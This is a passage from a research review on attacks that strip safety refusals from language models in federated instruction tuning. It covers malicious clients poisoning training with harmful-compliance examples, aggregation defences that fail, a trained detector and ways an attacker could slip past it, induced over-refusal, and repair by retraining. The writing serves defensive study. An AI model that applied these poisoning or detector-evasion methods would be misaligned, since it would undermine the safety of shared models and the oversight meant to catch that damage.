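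In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) showed that a few malicious clients can easily remove a model's refusals. They trained Llama2-7B for 100 rounds with ten clients, three of them malicious, and the server drew three clients per round. The malicious clients trained on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They took these examples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, or had another language model write them. They did not boost their updates or tamper with the weights directly.

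The table shows the results when honest clients trained on LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Safety is the percentage of responses to harmful requests that an automated judge rated safe. Helpfulness is a score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general ability.

| Server's method | Safety, BeaverTails attack | Helpfulness | Safety, generated attack | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
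| FedAvg, no attack | 66.15 | 4.19 | 66.15 | 4.19 |
| FedAvg | 25.96 | 4.14 | 11.35 | 4.19 |
| Median | 23.85 | 3.88 | 13.65 | 3.95 |
| Trimmed mean | 26.35 | 4.20 | 9.62 | 3.71 |
| Krum | 27.88 | 4.16 | 16.73 | 4.14 |
| FedAvg, then repair | 84.23 | 4.23 | 83.08 | 4.18 |

The attack greatly reduced safety but hardly changed helpfulness, so an operator who measured only helpfulness would have missed it, just as one who measures only clean accuracy would miss ARU. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) likewise warns that a model's usefulness after fine-tuning is not evidence that its safety behaviour has survived.

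Robust aggregation barely helped. Ye and colleagues report an improvement of no more than 4% from older defences. Some of their results show larger gains, including 15 points on a simpler test that searches answers for typical refusal phrases, but none of these defences came close to restoring the original safety. The comparison puts the median at a disadvantage, because at least two of the three clients drawn were malicious in about 18% of rounds.

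Ye and colleagues explain that honest and malicious clients train for similar goals. Both teach the model to answer requests in detail, but the malicious clients use harmful requests instead of ordinary ones. When the researchers compared the clients' updates by cosine similarity, the malicious updates did not form a separate group.

### Newer attacks and a trained detector

Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, repeated the attack on a newer model, Llama3.1-8B. Safety fell from 75.77 to 20.77 with 20% malicious clients and to 14.81 with 30%. Helpfulness rose from 2.72 to 3.18, much as clean accuracy rose under ARU. The researchers also tried seven aggregation defences, including trimmed mean, FoolsGold and FLAME, but safety stayed between 11 and 21.

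They also found that a simple linear classifier can recognise the malicious updates. They train it before the federation starts, using LoRA updates from simulated honest and malicious clients. During federated training, the server gives less weight to clients whose updates the classifier flags as malicious, and skips a round if nearly all of them are flagged. The best version kept safety at 77.12 with 30% malicious clients and 75.38 with 50%. This is compatible with the finding by Ye and colleagues, because updates may form no visible groups and still differ in ways that a classifier can learn from labelled examples.

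The classifier had the advantage of training on other samples from the datasets the attackers used. It also needs the same random starting values for the LoRA adapters as the clients, works poorly on other base models, and becomes less accurate as the global model changes.

Tao and colleagues deal with this loss of accuracy in two ways, but an attacker could probably get around both. Two versions of the defence rate clients only in the first 20 of the 100 rounds and then keep the ratings fixed, so an attacker could behave honestly until round 21. The best version has each client train a second "shadow" set of adapters, used only for detection. A malicious client could train the shadow set on harmless data and attack with the main one. The second set also raises the reported memory use from about 21 to 41 GB.

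A server could train a similar detector for unhardening by simulating ARU attacks on public images. The server would have to see individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents.

A model can also become less safe without any malicious clients. In *FedDetox*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on clients' data in which, unknown to the clients, 40% of the examples were harmful. An automated method for getting past refusals then succeeded in 77% of cases. To prevent this, they put a small filter on each device that finds harmful examples and replaces the answers with refusals. The filter protects against careless clients, but a malicious client can leave it off. Similarly, in adversarial training, a device with little computing power may skip PGD and so weaken the model's robustness without attacking it.

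### What repair achieved

Ye and colleagues repaired the model after the last round. Another language model wrote 1,000 examples that paired harmful requests with refusals or ordinary requests with helpful answers. The server then trained the adapters on these examples for 500 steps, about a sixth of the 3,000 steps the clients had taken in total.

Repair raised safety above 80 after both attacks in the table, compared with 66.15 for the unattacked model. It therefore added safety training that the federation had lacked even without an attack. Repair also brought safety to between 82 and 88 whichever of seven aggregation rules the server had used to combine the updates.

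Safety after repair depended on the source of the examples. Existing public data raised safety only to 44.23 after the BeaverTails attack. With repair data generated by the attacked model, safety reached 72.88, but helpfulness fell to 3.73.

An attack can make a model refuse too much. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), malicious clients train on refusals so that the shared model refuses to discuss a topic they choose. A server that tests only whether the model refuses harmful requests would miss this attack, and repair data full of refusals would be unlikely to fix it.

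### Why refusals may be easier to repair

Learning to refuse harmful requests differs from learning to resist adversarial images. A model can learn to refuse from examples of a fairly recognisable kind of request, and a server can test refusal with a fixed list of such requests. Robustness requires the model to withstand small changes to any possible image. To test it, the server has to search for a change to each image that causes an error, and which changes do so depends on the model's current weights. Harmful requests disguised to get an answer are closer to adversarial examples, but the repair results above come from a benchmark of direct requests.

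The amount of training also differs greatly. A thousand examples and 500 steps were enough to teach Llama2-7B to refuse most harmful requests. The hardened CIFAR-10 classifier trained for 200 rounds on all forty clients' data and still misclassified more than half of the adversarial images. A server with a few thousand images would probably recover much less of the robustness that ARU removes.

Unhardening may be easier to reverse in one respect than the loss of refusals in the experiments with language models, because the honest clients in a hardened system already do adversarial training. In the language model experiments, the honest clients trained mostly on ordinary conversations and did little to restore the refusals. After an ARU attack, a server that had found a way to keep the attackers out could combine its own adversarial training with more rounds from the honest clients.
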